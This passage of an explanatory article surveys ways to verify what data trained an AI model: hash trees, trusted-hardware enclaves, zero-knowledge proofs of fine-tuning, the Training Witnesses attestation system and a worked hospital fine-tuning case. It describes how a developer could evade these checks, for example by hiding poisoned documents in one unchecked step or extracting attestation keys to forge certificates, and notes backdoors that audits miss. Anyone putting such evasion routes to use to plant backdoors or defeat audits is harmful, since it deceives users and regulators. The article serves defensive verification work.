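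A hash tree lets the developer reveal part of the data later. The developer hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left to publish. To prove that a document belongs to a dataset of a million documents, they reveal only that document and about 20 hashes. Proving that a document is absent is harder, and a copy with one extra comma would have a completely different hash.

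However, nothing connects the published hash to the weights, so the developer could commit to a harmless dataset and train on another. To address this, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed adding details of the training steps to the tree so that a verifier could repeat them. This method assumes that training is deterministic and requires the verifier to see the data.

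### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. The hardware then signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. A developer could train a model this way, publish a hash of the dataset while keeping the data secret, and use the signed statement to prove that the dataset with that hash produced the weights.

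Researchers have built several such systems. Atlas uses Intel's enclaves and writes each training step to a public log. AICert uses a security chip that measures a machine's software as the machine starts, and it links the hashes of the dataset and settings to the resulting weights. AICert supports fine-tuning, but only in an environment its developers prepared.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, write that trusted hardware is fast but requires users to trust the manufacturer and the enclave's design. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. The developer, whom the user wants to check, has the best opportunity to attack the enclave because the developer has the machine.

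### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust hardware. The developer commits to the data and weights, much as they would by publishing a hash, and then proves mathematically that a stated calculation on them gave a stated result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

To make such a proof, the developer writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a neural network's computation is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck can prove a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must give a matching answer. A developer who started with a false total would almost certainly give a wrong answer at some point.

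According to Xia and colleagues, this is slow partly because the proof often uses 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the software processes one layer at a time.

The systems in the table ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only a rough guide.

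| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| Kaizen | One step of full training | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
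| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step itself. VeriLoRA and VFT both cover only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original model unchanged. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques.

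Their own system, zkLLMPoT, avoids the training altogether. The developer first commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor choose some text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it, and the developer proves how well the model predicts that text. The cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. (The times in the table cover the main operations, not yet a complete proof.)

This could help regulators check a closed model, for example by testing whether it has memorised a particular medical record. For an open-weight model it adds little, because anyone can run the weights and measure the score themselves. It also wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to choose text that triggers it.

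A proof of training doesn't show that the data were harmless. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verifying the training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that partly addresses this. The developer proves that the committed data produced the weights and has to answer auditors' later questions with further proofs, but the auditors have to know what to ask.

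### Training Witnesses

Earlier attempts to verify secret or partly secret training used statistics. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any method a developer can use to convince a verifier of what data a model was trained on. One of the paper's tests uses the fact that models do unusually well, for a short time, on examples they have just been trained on. If a checkpoint doesn't do this on the data the developer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false. The test is much worse at detecting extra data, because a model can show the expected effect on every declared example and still have been trained on others.

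*Training Witnesses*, which Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma wrote in September 2026, aims to catch added data too. Their system runs an attestation program next to the training program, on the developer's own machines. For every training step, it does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data before the step, and of the weights and the optimizer's state afterwards.
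2. It uses a hash of these records to decide at random whether to check the step. The developer can't know the answer before committing to the result.
3. If it chooses the step, it repeats the calculation from the earlier state, with the declared data and training code, and compares the results.
4. It signs the record, connects it to the previous one with a hash, and replaces the signing key.

A verifier can check the finished chain of records, called a certificate, on a single processor core without repeating any training. The fingerprints at the end of each step must match those at the start of the next, so the developer can't swap the weights between steps without detection.

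Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program first makes a much smaller sketch of them. It multiplies each row of weights by a fixed table of random numbers and hashes the result. Suppose a row contains the weights 3, 6 and 9, and the table has a single column with the numbers 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3:

    original:             3/3 + 12/3 + 18/3  =  11
    first weight to 9:    9/3 + 12/3 + 18/3  =  13
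    second also to 3:     9/3 +  6/3 + 18/3  =  11

Changing one weight always changes the sketch. A cheater can restore the sketch's original value only by changing a second weight. With more columns, they have to change more weights, at least 101 in a row if there are 100 columns. When the program repeats a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, and it is more likely to pick a changed weight if there are many.

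Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It rejected nearly all runs of the smallest model in which they had randomly altered the weights. They also tried to train a model to behave differently on chosen texts without changing its sketch, but the sketch revealed every attempt they report.

With 1% of steps checked, training a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This slowdown is far smaller than the roughly sevenfold one for Open-1B, but conditions were favourable because the program could copy data while the GPUs waited for each other.

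The system also caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research suggests an attacker needs. But these tests spread the altered data evenly over the run. With only 1% of steps checked, a developer who put a few poisoned documents into a single step would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, much as one altered step of Open-1B would probably escape random checks. The developer can't keep trying until the random choice is favourable, because the verifier registers each attempt in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

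For an open-weight release, the certificate can show that particular test questions were not in the training data. A model trained on those questions would get a misleadingly good score. The certificate contains a hash of every short run of tokens in the data, so a user can hash a question and look for a match. This check would miss a reworded question. The certificate also does not reveal the rest of the data, so a user can confirm the whole dataset only if the developer discloses it.

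Copyright holders could look up their own texts in the same way, so a developer who keeps data secret for fear of being sued has a good reason not to publish a certificate.

The system also makes the large assumption that scrambling the attestation program's code stops developers from extracting its keys or changing what it does, even though it runs on their machines. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption and describe the program's protection against other code in the same Python process as "best-effort". A developer who did extract the keys could sign a valid certificate for training that never happened. SLSA's Level 3, by comparison, keeps the signing key away from the people whose build it certifies. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the assumption that scrambling works.

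Verifiers also need the model's starting state and have to assume that nothing harmful is hidden in it. The system is currently used mainly for a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certified training runs.

### Checking one fine-tuned model

Suppose Nora works for a hospital and fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights to draft replies to patients' letters. She uses LoRA for 1,000 steps and publishes the adapter with a signed description, shown here with invented hashes:

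    base model:    6f20...
    data:          letters.jsonl, b93c...
    script:        train.py, commit 71ad...
    result:        adapter file, e05b...

If Nora also publishes the letters, Erik can check their hash, search them for anything suspicious and run the script himself. With the same type of GPU, the same software versions and deterministic settings, he should get exactly the same file, which would show that the adapter came from this base model, these letters and this script. If Nora didn't record her GPU and software versions, he would probably get a different file and learn little from it.

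But the letters contain patients' names and diagnoses, so Nora keeps them secret. Erik can still check her signature, read the script, and confirm that the base model has the hash she named. Because the adapter is a separate file, he knows the rest of the model is unchanged. He can't tell whether she trained the adapter on the letters or on something else.

| Question | With the letters | Without them |
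|---|---|---|
| Did Nora publish this adapter? | Yes, from the signature | Yes, from the signature |
| Is the rest of the model the named base model? | Yes, from its hash | Yes, from its hash |
| Did the declared data and script produce the adapter? | Yes, if a rerun matches exactly | Only with a training record, trusted hardware or a proof |
| Do the letters contain anything harmful? | Erik can search them | Unknown |
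| Does the base model have a backdoor? | Unknown | Unknown |

Nora could help with the third question in several ways. She could train on a platform that signs a record, if Erik trusts the platform, or on trusted hardware, if he trusts the manufacturer. Training Witnesses would add little to the cost, but it would repeat only about ten of her 1,000 steps. At VeriLoRA's speeds, a zero-knowledge proof of all 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours on one large GPU. A hospital that does this once could afford it, and Erik wouldn't have to trust Nora's machines.

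From any of these, Erik would know that the file b93c... went into the adapter, but he would still have to take Nora's word for the file's contents. She could show the letters to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could read them, repeat the fine-tuning and sign a report, as Debian's rebuilders do. Erik would then depend on that one auditor, because nobody else could repeat the check.
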